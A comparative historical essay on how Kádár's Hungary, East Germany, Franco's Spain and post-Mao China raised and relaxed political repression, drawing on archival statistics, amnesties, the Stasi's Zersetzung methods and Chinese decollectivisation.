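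Kádár wanted more executions than the courts were ordering. By October 1957 the state had executed 110 people for their role in the 1956 revolution. That December, Rubicon reports, he complained to the party leadership that the "major physical annihilation" of the revolution's main leaders had still not happened. The regime executed Imre Nagy, the revolution's prime minister, in June 1958. In all, Hungarian courts convicted 26,621 people of taking part in the revolution, the police interned another 13,000, and the state executed 228, the last on 26 August 1961.

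Kádár's government may have killed people who could no longer fight out of revenge. It may also have wanted to deter a second rising, which the Soviet army could crush but not prevent. Kádár would hardly have survived as leader if Moscow had needed to rescue him twice. The choice of victims gives some support to the deterrence explanation. Young men who had fought with weapons received most of the death sentences, while trials of local council leaders reached almost every community and broke up the networks through which people had organised. Nagy, while he lived, was also a possible replacement for Kádár. But the executions went on for so long after the country fell quiet that fear of another rising probably doesn't explain all of them.

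### The amnesty of 1963 and the bargain behind it

The government declared partial amnesties in 1959 and 1960 and a "general" one in 1963. The 1963 amnesty was part of a bargain. Since the invasion, the United Nations had neither accepted nor rejected the credentials of Hungary's delegates, and the General Assembly kept returning to what diplomats called the Hungarian Question. László Borhi reconstructs the negotiations from Hungarian and American archives.

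In August 1961 American diplomats told the Hungarians that the United States would drop the Hungarian question if Hungary freed the prisoners of 1956. The Hungarian leaders treated this as interference in their internal affairs. Over the following year the Americans looked for wording Kádár could accept. They stopped using the word "amnesty" and handed over a text that both sides agreed not to call a diplomatic note. Khrushchev told Kádár that there was nothing wrong with the American terms. In November 1962 the Hungarian party congress announced that 95 percent of those convicted over 1956 were already free. The amnesty decree followed four months later, on 22 March 1963 according to the Hungarian chronology published by Arcanum, and the United Nations accepted Hungary's credentials that May.

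The Soviet guarantee seems to have delayed this outcome. Borhi, in *Dealing with Dictatorship*, finds that the Hungarian leaders could be rigid because they knew the Soviet Union would support them, even in a dispute that Moscow wanted to settle. A weaker regime might have had to make a deal over its prisoners sooner. Borhi attributes the eventual deal to economics. Kádár wanted to modernise the country and told an American diplomat that he hoped to reach parity with Austria. Modernisation required trade with the West, and the State Department would not normalise relations while the prisoners of 1956 remained in jail.

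The bargain explains the last releases better than the relaxation as a whole. According to Rubicon, the 1963 decree freed 3,480 people. If 95 percent of the 26,621 people convicted over 1956 were already out, only about 1,300 remained in prison. The decree also covered officials who had abused their power in the Stalinist years and people accused of other crimes against the state, which may account for the other people freed. Most of the revolution's prisoners had been released before the diplomats finished negotiating, because of an earlier amnesty or because they had served their sentences.

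In Hungary, the regime was secure well before it relaxed repression. By the end of 1957 American officials could see that it would last. Kádár had Khrushchev's firm support, and his old rival Rákosi was stuck in Moscow. The first partial amnesty came more than a year later, and the general amnesty more than five years later. Most of the trials took place after the regime was secure, which suggests that security alone was not enough to end the reprisals.

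### What Kádár tolerated and what he didn't

Rákosi had treated anyone who was not with the party as its enemy, but by early 1962 Kádár was saying that whoever was not against the party was with it. People no longer had to pretend to be enthusiastic, provided they left politics alone. Time's 1963 report *Hungary Humanizing Communism* describes how Kádár dismissed Stalinist officials, appointed non-Communists to the cabinet and invited refugees to come home. Living standards also rose, and the government counted on this to win support.

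Political punishment fell far below even its level before the revolution. Hungarian criminal courts convicted 26,507 people of narrowly political crimes between 1950 and 1953, or more than 6,000 a year. From 1966 to 1970, according to *The Crimes of the Communist Regime in Hungary*, the authorities prosecuted about 600 people a year for "incitement", which could mean criticising the system or telling a political joke. There were 991 such cases in 1966, the tenth anniversary of the revolution, and 400 in 1970. About a hundred people a year went to prison. In 1977 the state held 159 people on political sentences.

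Opposition remained illegal, however mild. Parliament had a single governing programme, and voters had no alternative to the ruling party. Newspapers had no official censor, but from the later 1960s party officials called editors to regular meetings and told them what to print. The party also had a list of authors whom publishers were not to publish, which it avoided writing down even for its own use. Police beat young men for wearing long hair, and courts jailed conscientious objectors to military service.

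The amnesty decree excluded some of the revolution's fighters, including repeat offenders and many of those who had killed Soviet soldiers. Benjámin Hercegh, a rebel from Budapest's Baross Square, stayed in prison until 1975, and two men sentenced with him died there.

Kádár's mildness also depended on the terror that came before it. *The Crimes of the Communist Regime in Hungary* concludes that memories of the years up to the early 1960s deterred people until the late 1970s. This resembles Machiavelli's account of cruelty used well, in which a ruler inflicts the necessary cruelties all at once, though Kádár's terror lasted nearly five years. The light punishments of the 1970s therefore don't show how lightly he could have governed without the earlier executions. Because there was no second uprising, we also don't know whether he would have resumed them in response to one.

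### East Germany after the Wall

By the summer of 1961, East Germany was losing large numbers of young, well-trained workers because anyone could take a train to West Berlin and stay there. Ulbricht closed the border on 13 August. The Soviet army already protected his regime against revolt, and the Wall now gave the regime control over people who would otherwise have left.

Repression rose at once. The authorities arrested 1,100 people in the first three days and 6,041 by 4 September, according to Münkel's study of secret police files, *Unruhe im eingeschlossenen Land* (2011). They kept 3,108 of them in custody. By the end of the year they had jailed 2,141 people for slandering the state or hostile propaganda. Nearly 30 percent of all prison inmates were then serving time for crimes against the state, according to Wunschik's *Political prisoners in the German Democratic Republic* (2020).

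The sentences could be very harsh. In the town of Strausberg, five youths who called themselves the Ted Herold Club, after a West German rock singer, painted slogans demanding free elections and set fire to a collective farm's barn. A month later a court sentenced two of them to life in prison.

Fear among the leaders was one reason for the arrests. People were angry at being locked in, factory workers were stopping work and protesting, and the leaders still carried what Münkel calls a trauma from the 1953 uprising. The Wall also had serious gaps in its early months, and growing numbers of soldiers deserted, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection from the secret police archive.

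But Münkel finds a second motive that is harder to reconcile with the instrumental view: the rulers and their supporters felt triumphant. While people could still leave, every harsh measure had driven out some doctors and engineers. With the border closed, the party believed it could build the society it wanted without such restraint. It forced reluctant farmers to work their land collectively and pressed workers to produce more for the same pay. Closing the border had made the government safer, but it had also removed some of the protection ordinary people had from their government, because they could no longer threaten to leave.

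The wave of arrests did not last. In December 1961 Erich Mielke, the minister who ran the secret police, told his senior officers that they could not go on arresting people at that rate.

### The opening of 1963 and its end

A brief thaw followed. In 1963 Ulbricht launched the New Economic System, which gave factory managers more freedom and let them base some decisions on profit. That September the party leadership told officials, in a statement on youth, to trust young people more and worry less about how they danced. Beat bands multiplied, a new radio station played Western-style music, and the state film studio began shooting films about careerists and unjust judges.

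The order of events fits the instrumental view quite well. The regime closed the border, punished the protesters and then eased repression once the country was calm. The reversal fits less well, because no new uprising prompted it. In October 1965 the authorities in Leipzig banned most of the city's beat bands, and police used water cannon to break up the young people who gathered in protest. In December the party's Central Committee held its eleventh plenum, which was supposed to deal with the economy. Honecker, then the party secretary for security, used it to attack films, books and youth culture as immoral and harmful to the state. The party shelved most of that year's important films and banned the singer Wolf Biermann from performing or publishing.

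The economic reform was running into trouble, and the leaders may have welcomed a change of subject. Brezhnev, who had less patience with experiments, had replaced Khrushchev as guarantor the year before. The party also had a very broad idea of what counted as a threat. Münkel writes that after 1961 the secret police classed each new fashion or style of music as a danger to socialism because it challenged the official youth organisation's monopoly. The simpler explanation is that the leaders wanted to decide how young people lived, though a defender of the instrumental view could count guitar music as a threat too.

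Punishment later grew harsher again. Wunschik reports that the 1968 penal code raised sentences for political offences and that arrests jumped after Honecker took over in 1971. By 1973, despite an amnesty the year before, the prisons held more than 48,000 prisoners of all kinds, as many as in 1956. Through the 1970s and 1980s, courts passed between 3,000 and 5,000 political sentences a year, most of them on people caught trying to flee the country.

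### The Stasi and Zersetzung

Münkel finds that the great expansion of the secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, came after the Wall was built, when it might have been expected to have less to do. The Stasi had used the crisis of 1961 to take over tasks from other agencies, and it later involved itself in farm machinery, factory discipline and the death rate of cattle. In its last years it had 91,000 employees, one for every 187 East Germans, and some 180,000 informers.

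With this staff the Stasi could damage people without arresting them, a method it called *Zersetzung* (decomposition or corrosion). Mielke's Directive 1/76, issued in January 1976, set out the procedure. A case usually began with a hint that someone had broken the law. Officers investigated the person's family, friends and colleagues, then wrote a plan of measures, which Stasi-Mediathek describes as a means of unsettling political opponents.

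The directive recommended ruining a person's reputation by mixing true and false information that the target could not disprove. It also recommended arranging failures at work to destroy the person's confidence, and stirring up suspicion between members of a group. The target might lose a promotion, then a circle of friends, then a marriage, with no way of knowing that one office had planned all three. The Soviet KGB's warnings, by contrast, worked because the person knew who was watching.

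The Stasi used the same approach inside prisons. According to Wunschik's *Der politische Strafvollzug in der Ära Honecker* (2021), officers spread rumours that certain inmates were informers so that other prisoners would shun them. They targeted inmates who had refused to inform and whom they considered especially dangerous.

Wunschik attributes this secrecy to the regime's concern for Western opinion. For two decades West Germany had treated East Germany as an illegitimate state, and most non-communist governments had refused to recognise it. Recognition came in the early 1970s, and East Germany joined the United Nations in 1973. In 1975 Honecker signed the Helsinki Final Act, in which European governments promised to respect human rights. Western journalists and Amnesty International could report the name, date and charge when someone was arrested, but had very little to report when someone's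 career was ruined. The official who ran the prisons in the 1980s had orders to protect them from Western criticism, and assaults by guards became rarer than in the 1950s.

*“Zersetzung” as a Form of Modern Repression* proposes that binding human rights law generally leads rulers to adopt forms of repression that outsiders find harder to detect. The East German case only partly supports this. The Stasi did turn to hidden methods as the state sought respectability, but Zersetzung added to imprisonment more than it replaced it, and the courts still passed thousands of political sentences a year.

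### Why one guarantee had different results

By the 1970s, levels of repression in the two countries had diverged. Hungary was imprisoning about a hundred people a year for political reasons, while East Germany, with less than twice the population, was sentencing several thousand. The definitions of political crime behind these figures differ slightly, and escape attempts inflate the East German total. But even if nine in ten of the East German cases were escape attempts, 300 to 500 a year would remain.

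Both regimes had lived through an uprising, so that experience alone can't explain the difference between them. Kádár and Ulbricht also drew different lessons from their uprisings. The Hungarian party's power had collapsed within days, and Kádár concluded that he should avoid provoking people over things that didn't matter to his rule. East Germany's leaders remembered 1953 and so treated every work stoppage as the possible start of another revolt.

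The rival state next door explains more. West Germany was richer, gave East Germans citizenship on arrival and broadcast to them every evening, while Hungarians had no second Hungary to move to. In 1961 the Stasi estimated that about 80 percent of the 13,000 workers at the Zeiss optical works in Jena were repeating arguments from Western radio and television. Soviet troops could keep the party in office but couldn't stop people from wanting to leave, and the regime jailed those who tried because it feared that the country would otherwise empty. Most of its political prisoners after 1970 had been jailed for trying to leave. The rivalry explains the attack on films and beat music less easily, although the party did regard both as Western imports.

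The leaders' aims also mattered. Kádár's government finished collectivising the farms in 1961, and the general amnesty came two years later. By then he had carried out the most coercive part of his programme, and his next aim, a higher standard of living, required willing workers and Western trade. Honecker, by contrast, was still trying to produce a particular kind of socialist citizen in the 1970s. The two men's life stories are a poor guide to their aims, since Kádár had been imprisoned under Rákosi and Honecker under the Nazis, yet both later imprisoned many people.

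The need for foreign money pushed the two regimes in opposite directions. Political prisoners were a diplomatic burden to Kádár because Hungary could not have normal relations with the United States until it released those it had imprisoned over the 1956 uprising. In East Germany, the West German government bought the freedom of about 1,200 prisoners a year from 1963, some 33,000 in all, and Wunschik puts its total spending at 3.4 billion marks. A political prisoner could therefore be worth hard currency to Honecker, though this does not show that the police arrested people in order to sell them.

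Czechoslovakia, a third comparison, had no Soviet garrison until August 1968, when Soviet-led armies invaded to stop the reforms of the Prague Spring. A communist court had sentenced the new leader, Gustáv Husák, to life in prison in 1954. His government expelled hundreds of thousands of people from the party and drove many of them out of their professions, so that professors and journalists ended up stoking boilers. But it did not execute people on anything like the scale that Hungary had. Cuhra's *In the shadow of liberalization* (2006) finds that courts sentenced more people for political crimes carrying more than five years in prison in 1962 alone than in the twenty years from 1969 to 1989.

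The Czechoslovak regime was milder with Soviet troops in the country than without them, but this is weaker evidence for the guarantee's effect because the harshest sentencing ended several years before the troops arrived. Courts convicted around 5,000 people a year on political charges until 1961, many of them farmers who resisted collectivisation, and by then the party had eliminated nearly all the larger private farms. The Czechs and Slovaks had also met the invasion largely without weapons, so Husák had few fighters to punish.

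The guarantee ended in 1989. Mikhail Gorbachev kept Soviet troops in their barracks while crowds filled East German cities that autumn. The regime collapsed within weeks, although the Stasi was about as large as it had ever been.

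## Spain under Franco

General Francisco Franco declared the Spanish Civil War over on 1 April 1939. He and other officers had rebelled in July 1936 against the elected government of the Spanish Republic, and by then they had defeated its army, occupied all its territory and driven hundreds of thousands of its supporters into France. The new regime did not need a foreign army to stay and protect it. If rulers repress mainly to keep power, repression should have fallen quickly after this victory.

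The regime shot tens of thousands of people and held more than a quarter of a million in prison. These reprisals continued after the enemy could no longer fight, as they did in Hungary after 1956, but they were many times larger in Spain.

### Executions and prisoners after the victory

Ruiz (2005), in *A Spanish Genocide*, reports a consensus of about 50,000 executions after the war, on top of some 100,000 by Franco's side during it. The estimate rests on the work of local historians, who combined cemetery and death registers with interviews. It is not quite settled, since a Francoist general admitted to no more than 22,716 in 1977 and Paul Preston's *The Spanish Holocaust* (2012) puts the number near 20,000. Counts of executions also leave out prisoners who starved. According to *Morir de hambre en las cárceles de Franco (1939-1945)*, officials were prescribing diets of foods that had long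 stopped reaching the prisons.

The number of prisoners peaked around the start of 1940, when about one Spaniard in a hundred was behind bars.

| Year | Prisoners on 1 January (rounded official figures) | Civil war prisoners paroled during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 271,000 | no figure |
| 1941 | 233,000 | 47,234 |
| 1942 | 159,000 | 29,353 |
| 1943 | 124,000 | 57,549 |
| 1944 | 74,000 | 24,721 |
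| 1945 | 54,000 | 9,860 |

The parole figures come from internal justice ministry papers that Ruiz found. Many historians distrust the official prison totals, and Ruiz thinks the true number of prisoners in November 1940 probably exceeded 280,000. But Rodríguez Teijeiro (2008), in *Los espacios de reclusión franquistas en Galicia*, defends the January counts in the state's statistical yearbook, especially those from 1942 on, when the yearbook began to list political and common prisoners separately.

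Before the war, on 1 January 1936, Spain had 34,526 prisoners, according to *La población penal española*, a newspaper article defending the regime. Even that was unusually high, because the Republic was still holding people it had jailed after a failed left-wing rising in October 1934.

### Revenge, purification and fear

The military courts convicted people of "military rebellion" for supporting the government that Franco had rebelled against. His brother-in-law Ramón Serrano Suñer, interior minister at the end of the war, later called this "justice turned on its head". The courts applied the rule so mechanically that they sometimes punished Franco's own side. Julián Vidal Torres had spied for Franco in Madrid and negotiated the surrender of Guadalajara. A tribunal sentenced him to twelve years in 1941 because his cover had been a job as a prosecutor in a Republican court, though jailing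 a loyal spy did nothing to keep Franco in power.

Revenge explains many of the death sentences. Republicans had killed perhaps 8,800 suspected Franco sympathisers in Madrid during the war, and Ruiz finds that the courts there gave death sentences mostly to people they blamed for such killings. In July 1939 a tribunal tried the whole Republican leadership of the village of Valdepiélagos. It condemned two men to death for the murder of a local fascist leader and sent the Communist mayor to prison for confiscating property. A ruler who mainly feared future resistance would have cared more about who could organise it than about who had committed killings in 1936.

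The courts also executed leaders who had killed nobody. The mayor of Leganés, a town outside Madrid, was executed because outsiders had murdered a monk there during his term, although the tribunal accepted that he had helped other monks. Some historians, among them Francisco Espinosa and Francisco Moreno, regard the trials as a legal cover for a plan to exterminate the left. Ruiz disagrees, partly because most defendants survived. In the province of Albacete, only about 3 percent of military sentences ended in execution, and the most common sentence was twelve to twenty years. The trials were still unfair. Defendants usually met their lawyer, always an army officer, a few hours before the hearing.

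The regime also wanted to change the people it kept alive, as an end in itself. *Aislar para convertir* (Gómez Bravo, 2018) describes a prison programme meant to turn Republicans into good Catholics, good Spaniards and obedient workers. A Jesuit, José Pérez del Pulgar, designed it in 1938. Prisoners shortened their sentences by working and, from 1940, also by taking religious or other instruction. Chaplains certified that they had repented. Local committees paid a small allowance to the families of working prisoners and monitored the families' behaviour. If a wife or child got into trouble, the prisoner lost all the time he had earned off his sentence.

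Fear of real enemies only partly explains the repression. Communist-led guerrillas fought on in the mountains, but Ruiz cites an estimate that they numbered at most 7,500 in total from 1939 to 1952, and they were most active in the mid-1940s, after executions had become less frequent. The Second World War began five months after Franco's victory, but the regime carried out most of its executions in 1939 and 1940, well before the war turned against his German and Italian friends. Even Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, seems to have been taken aback by the scale of the repression when he visited in October 1940, and he advised Franco to win the workers over.

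The best argument for the instrumental view is that much of the post-war killing took place in areas that Franco had only just captured. In provinces his forces had taken in 1936, most of the killing was over by that December. In the city of Seville they killed 3,028 people between July 1936 and February 1937, and 137 in the next eight months. The executions of 1939 and 1940 were therefore partly the regime's first reprisals against opponents in Madrid, Valencia and Barcelona, and one could call that pacification. But the killings of 1936 took place while the rebels were still fighting the war. Colonel Juan Yagüe, who ordered captured militiamen shot in the bullring at Badajoz that August, told an American journalist that he could not have left them loose in his rear. After the war ended in April 1939, the army no longer had a rear to protect.

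### Emptying the prisons, 1940 to 1945

By Ruiz's figures, 72.5 percent of the executions in Madrid after the Civil War, and 84.5 percent of those in Barcelona, took place in 1939 and 1940. These counts don't fit the explanation historians have often given, which credits the Allies with ending the mass executions in 1942 and 1943, when the Second World War turned, or in 1945.

He argues instead that the regime had arrested more people than it could handle. Spain's prisons had room for about 20,000 people in 1939, and Madrid alone probably had 50,000 prisoners. In October 1940 the director of prisons, Máximo Cuervo, told Franco that 94,286 people were still waiting for a trial and another 33,896 were waiting for a superior to confirm their sentences.

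On 25 January 1940 Franco's office issued an order listing 82 kinds of rebellion and the penalty for each. Seventeen carried an automatic death sentence, and thirteen of those involved taking part in murders. The order also set up commissions in every province to review earlier sentences, which they could reduce but not increase. Del Águila Torres (2015), in *La represión política a través de la jurisdicción de guerra*, counts 142,398 files in the central commission's archive. He takes the reviews as an admission by the regime that its courts had punished similar acts very differently. The commissions were slow at first, and Yagüe, by then the air minister, was among those who complained to Franco that they were too harsh.

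In April 1941 the government made everyone serving twelve years or less for civil war offences eligible for parole. It raised the limit to twenty years in March 1943 and to thirty that December, except for those whom the courts held responsible for murders. It paroled some 134,000 people between 1941 and 1943.

The largest releases came in 1943, when Franco's position was weakening. Mussolini fell in July, and in September several of Franco's own senior generals asked him in writing to consider restoring the monarchy. A regime that eased repression only when it felt safer would have waited. A defender of the instrumental view can answer that victory had left the prisoners harmless, so freeing them carried little risk even then. That is probably right, and it makes security a condition of the releases. But the prisoners had been just as harmless in 1939, so their harmlessness doesn't explain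 the timing. The difference by 1943 was that the prisons were full and the courts could not keep up.

Parole gave the state other ways to control people. Many parolees could not go home, and the justice ministry eventually sent them at least 250 kilometres away. Gómez Bravo describes the case of Francisco Martínez González, a labourer from Murcia released in 1948 with certificates of good conduct from the prison, a nun, the police and the bishop's office. The local board still refused to return his driving licence or let him travel without giving notice. Mayors, priests, policemen and ruling-party officials decided such cases until the government dissolved the supervision service in 1954.

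### The guerrillas, the American bases and the United Nations

In the late 1940s, the regime increased repression in response to a growing threat. As the guerrilla war grew, the government issued a decree against "banditry and terrorism" in April 1947 that sent suspects to military courts. Galicia's provincial prisons held more people in 1949 and 1950 than in 1945, and Rodríguez Teijeiro attributes the rise partly to operations against the guerrillas.

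Foreign governments were hostile to Franco too, and in 1946 the United Nations recommended that its members withdraw their ambassadors from Madrid. The Cold War ended this isolation. In September 1953 the United States agreed to give him aid in return for military bases, and in December 1955 Spain joined the United Nations. His police had defeated the guerrillas by 1952, and by the end of 1955 neither Spain's population nor any foreign power was likely to overthrow the regime.

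Most of the fall in repression came before the American agreement. The regime pardoned most remaining civil war prisoners in October 1945, and by February 1952, a year and a half before the agreement, only 829 people were still serving sentences for civil war offences. After 1955 the regime added new means of repression. In 1956, after student protests, it declared its first state of exception, which temporarily suspended the few civil rights Spaniards formally had. In January 1958 it gave Enrique Eymar, an army colonel who had already prepared thousands of military trials, authority over "extremist activities" throughout the country.

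Executions had thus fallen within about two years of victory, but military courts went on trying peaceful opponents for more than two decades.

### The softening of the 1960s

By 1959 the regime was close to running out of foreign currency, so a new group of economic ministers opened the country to trade and foreign investment. About six million foreigners visited Spain in 1960 and more than thirty million in 1973. In 1962 the government asked for talks with the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. Spanish opposition figures responded at a congress in Munich that June, where delegates declared that member countries should have free elections, free unions and no government censorship. The press in Madrid called the meeting a conspiracy.

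Nuñez de Prado Clavell and Ramirez Ruiz (2013), in *La oposición al franquismo en las sentencias del TOP*, trace the Court of Public Order to Spain's bid for European acceptance. In late 1962 the International Commission of Jurists, a lawyers' organisation in Geneva, published a report that criticised Spain for trying political cases in military courts. The government created the new court by a law of 2 December 1963. It had civilian judges and gave lighter sentences. It tried people for illegal association, propaganda, demonstrations and insults to the head of state. The justice minister chose its judges, and these acts remained crimes.

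Del Águila Torres argues that the cabinet delayed the law so that Julián Grimau, a Communist organiser, could be executed. Police arrested Grimau in November 1962 and, by del Águila Torres's account, tortured him and threw him from a window. He survived, and a military court condemned him for acts he had allegedly committed as a Republican policeman during the civil war. The cabinet was already discussing the bill for the new court on 5 April 1963, but ministers kept it out of the minutes because, on this argument, formal approval would have saved Grimau. A firing squad shot him on 20 April, and the cabinet sent the bill to parliament on 3 May. Franco had been secure for years and was courting Europe, yet he accepted an international scandal to kill a man over events some 25 years earlier. Deterrence may have played a part, since Grimau was an active Communist, but revenge seems to have been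 a motive too.

Censorship eased next. Under a wartime law of 1938, officials read newspapers before publication and the government had the final say over who edited them. Manuel Fraga, the minister of information and tourism, replaced this law in March 1966. His press law ended compulsory prior censorship except in wartime or a state of exception. Publishers could choose their own editors, and asking officials for an opinion on a text was voluntary. But publishers had to deposit copies with the authorities shortly before distribution, and the government could then seize the edition, fine the paper or suspend it.

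The 1966 press law required respect for truth, morality, public order and the principles of the regime's political movement. These terms were vague, so editors had to guess what they could print and did part of the censor's job themselves. A wrong guess could ruin their business. The government suspended the daily *Madrid* for four months in 1968 and closed it permanently in 1971. Still, Spaniards could read far more in 1967 than in 1960, including reports of strikes.

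Spain's need for trade, tourists and respectability explains the timing of the softening better than the regime's security does. The regime was secure by 1955 and softened in the 1960s, which seems to fit the instrumental view, but protest was rising when planning for the new court began in 1962, a year of large strikes. Still, a regime in greater danger might not have risked softening.

### Repression rises again, 1967 to 1975

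Opposition grew as the country got richer. Workers organised illegal unions, students rejected the official student organisation, and ETA, an armed Basque separatist group, began killing in 1968. The government declared eleven states of exception, six of them in the 1960s. The one that began in January 1969 covered the whole country for two months and brought back prior censorship, less than three years after Fraga's law had ended it.

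The records of the Court of Public Order show the response year by year. The counts below are del Águila Torres's.

| Year | Cases opened | Verdicts | People tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 667 | 128 | 385 |
| 1965 | 311 | 113 | 304 |
| 1966 | 463 | 146 | 378 |
| 1967 | 617 | 155 | 374 |
| 1968 | 989 | 221 | 585 |
| 1969 | 1,101 | 354 | 946 |
| 1970 | 1,358 | 316 | 918 |
| 1971 | 1,360 | 332 | 911 |
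| 1972 | 1,695 | 326 | 717 |
| 1973 | 2,089 | 506 | 975 |
| 1974 | 2,382 | 567 | 1,107 |
| 1975 | 4,316 | 526 | 1,184 |
| 1976 | 5,312 | 201 | 370 |

Nuñez de Prado Clavell and Ramirez Ruiz conclude that the caseload broadly rose with opposition activity. In the 348 verdicts they read, leaving aside ordinary crimes, 53 percent of the offences involved the workers' movement, 23 percent Basque and other nationalists, and 15 percent students. Most of the rest were insults to Franco and similar offences, often committed by drunks.

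The court's caseload did not always follow the level of unrest. Official counts of strikes fell by more than half between 1970 and 1971, yet the court opened as many cases as before. Some of the later growth in cases also came about because in 1972 the government added a second investigating court and the system began handling illegal possession of weapons. Even at its busiest, in 1975, the court tried 1,184 people, whereas in October 1940 the prisons held 106,130 people convicted by military courts. As in the Soviet Union after 1956, repression rose and fell with the threat, but at a much lower level than before.

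The government went back to using military courts against armed opponents. In December 1970 a military court in Burgos tried sixteen people accused of belonging to ETA and sentenced six of them to death. Strikes and demonstrations broke out in the Basque Country, crowds protested in European capitals, and ETA kidnapped a West German consul. Franco commuted the death sentences on 30 December. A 1971 law confirmed that military courts would try organised terrorism.

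Foreign opinion had helped save six people from execution in 1970, but by 1975 the regime's survival was in doubt and Franco was less willing to give way. ETA had killed his prime minister, Luis Carrero Blanco, in December 1973, and the dictatorship in neighbouring Portugal had fallen in April 1974. Franco was 82 and ill. In March 1974 the state garrotted two men, one of them the anarchist Salvador Puig Antich. A decree against terrorism followed in August 1975, and within weeks military courts passed eleven death sentences, six of which Franco commuted. On 27 September firing squads shot two members of ETA and three of FRAP, a small revolutionary group that had attacked policemen. The Pope had asked for mercy, and most western European governments recalled their ambassadors.

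The late reversal is the best evidence from Spain for the instrumental view. Arrests increased, and emergency powers and finally executions returned, as the regime's future grew less certain, although Franco remained in charge throughout. The reversal also makes the softening of the 1960s look less secure in hindsight, because the government had kept the military courts and laws it needed to resume repression.

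Franco died on 20 November 1975. In 1976, a year of enormous strikes, the Public Order Court opened a record number of cases, but its verdicts fell by more than half. This was the first time since the court began that punishment fell while protest rose steeply. The new king's government, which was preparing for elections, issued an amnesty in July 1976 and abolished the court in January 1977.

### Linz's authoritarian regime and the violence it leaves out

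The most influential account of Franco's rule comes from the sociologist Juan Linz, who argued in *An Authoritarian Regime: The Case of Spain* (1964) that Spain belonged to a distinct type of regime, rather than being an unfinished democracy or a feeble copy of Nazi Germany. An authoritarian regime tolerates some pluralism. In Spain the army, the Church, monarchists, businessmen and the official party all had influence, though none answered to voters. Its rulers share a general mentality rather than a detailed ideology. It avoids mobilizing the public, except at certain moments, and its leader's power has unwritten but fairly predictable limits.

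If Linz is right, a secure hold on power should have reduced repression more in Spain than in the totalitarian regimes Arendt described, because a ruler who wants only obedience can stop repressing people once they obey. Spain in the mid-1960s fits this reasonably well. According to Ruiz, by then the regime expected at least passive acquiescence, and people who kept out of politics could mostly live undisturbed.

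Critics object that the definition does not mention killing. The historian Pelai Pagès, whom del Águila Torres quotes with approval, argues that the regime owed its power and long survival to violence, to the point that violence became part of its nature. On this view, the executions and prisons of the 1940s produced the quiet that Linz observed. Gómez Bravo's evidence supports this view, since fear had paralysed part of society by the time the state offered former prisoners any real review of their penalties in the 1950s.

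Linz's critics are right about the early years. The state made prisoners repent to a chaplain before it would release them, which suggests it wanted more than passivity, and Linz himself accepted that the regime had once had totalitarian ambitions. His categories describe Franco's government after it had largely given up those ambitions. They don't explain why it gave them up, and they can't show that a ruler with the same initial aims would have done so without overcrowded prisons and a need for foreign money.

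## China after Mao

Mao Zedong died on 9 September 1976. Within a month his chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, had arrested the Gang of Four, Mao's widow and her three closest allies. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had dismissed that April, returned to office in 1977 and had eased Hua out of real power by the start of 1980. In these years the Communist Party began to give farming families back control of their fields and labour, and cleared millions of people it had punished or branded as enemies.

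The party had won power in 1949 with its own army, and it had no organised rival either in 1976 or during the Cultural Revolution, the decade of purges and mass violence that Mao launched in 1966. *Justice Denied* (Chen 2026) cites the sociologist Andrew Walder's estimate, based on local histories, that between 1.1 and 1.6 million people died unnatural deaths from 1966 to 1971 and 22 to 23 million were persecuted. The party's security had not prevented this repression, so something else has to explain why it changed course after 1976.

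### The end of the communes

In the 1970s about four in five Chinese lived in the countryside, nearly all of them in people's communes. Each commune was divided into brigades, and each brigade into production teams of roughly fifteen to forty households. Officials decided what a team planted and who did which job. Members earned work points for their labour, and the points determined their share of what was left after the state took its grain. A household had no say over land, tools or output, and its members could not move away without permission.

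According to Unger's *Abandoning Collective Farming and the Effects on Labour*, many farmers had accepted collective farming because the team looked after them when they were ill. They turned against it in the 1970s, when the radicals around Mao made teams plant low-priced grain instead of cash crops, pressed them to "volunteer" grain to the state free of charge, and stopped families from raising extra pigs and chickens. Much of this was economic control more than repression. But officials also treated private farming as a political offence, a step down the "capitalist road", and to that extent the commune punished nonconformity.

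In late 1978 eighteen farmers in Xiaogang, a village in Anhui province, secretly divided their production team's land into family plots. Each family would hand over a share of its crop to the state and the commune and keep the rest. They feared another famine. By one estimate, the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward had killed 18 percent of Anhui's people between 1958 and 1961.

The Xiaogang arrangement gave families a much stronger incentive to work hard. If a family in a team of 25 households grew an extra 100 kilos of grain, it would receive about 4 kilos under equal sharing, but all 100 under the new arrangement, provided it had met its quota. The land still belonged to the team, so families could use it but not sell it.

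The party's leaders did not plan this system. In December 1978 the Central Committee's Third Plenum raised the prices the state paid for crops and allowed private plots, but declared that the commune structure "must be resolutely enforced". Local officials in Anhui kept quiet about the secret contracts, and the provincial party secretary, Wan Li, then permitted them openly. Gibson's *Aggregate and distributional impacts of China's household responsibility system* lists Guizhou, Sichuan and Guangdong among the other provinces whose leaders supported contracting, while Jiangsu's leader was less supportive of what critics saw as a return to capitalism. Much of the national leadership saw contracting as a stopgap for desperate places.

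Household farming nevertheless spread fast. Sun and Chen's *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth* reports that 1 percent of production teams had adopted it by the end of 1979 and 98 percent by the end of 1983. About two-thirds had switched by early 1982, when the party made household farming national policy. Beijing then pressured the provinces still holding out.

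The state loosened its control over farming largely by giving orders, and many villages did not choose the change. In 1983 Unger interviewed 28 emigrants who had recently visited their home villages in eleven provinces. In 24 of those villages, officials well above village level had made the decision alone. Provincial leaders had watched colleagues lose their posts for deviating from the party line, so when the line seemed to be changing they hurried to follow it. About three-quarters of the households in these villages welcomed the change.

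Farm output rose by more than 50 percent between 1978 and 1984, according to McMillan, Zhu and Whalley. Contracting was only one of the causes. The state also paid more for crops, and Gao (2017) stresses that farmers were using more chemical fertiliser and other modern inputs. To estimate the combined effect of the rural reforms, Gibson built a "synthetic China", a weighted average of countries such as Thailand, Myanmar and Indonesia whose food supply had followed China's closely before 1978. Between the period before 1978 and the period from then to 2000, food supply rose by 580 calories per person per day in China and by 250 in the synthetic version, so the estimated effect of the reforms is 330 calories.

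### Rehabilitation and the end of class labels

The party had also begun to reopen its old cases. Hu Yaobang took over its personnel department in December 1977 and sped up the work. His successor, Song Renqiong, wrote in his memoirs that by 1982 the party had re-examined and cleared 2.3 million officials whom it had formally investigated. The courts also reviewed their record. They had tried 400,000 "counter-revolutionary" cases during the Cultural Revolution, and the Supreme Court later admitted that virtually all the convictions were wrong.

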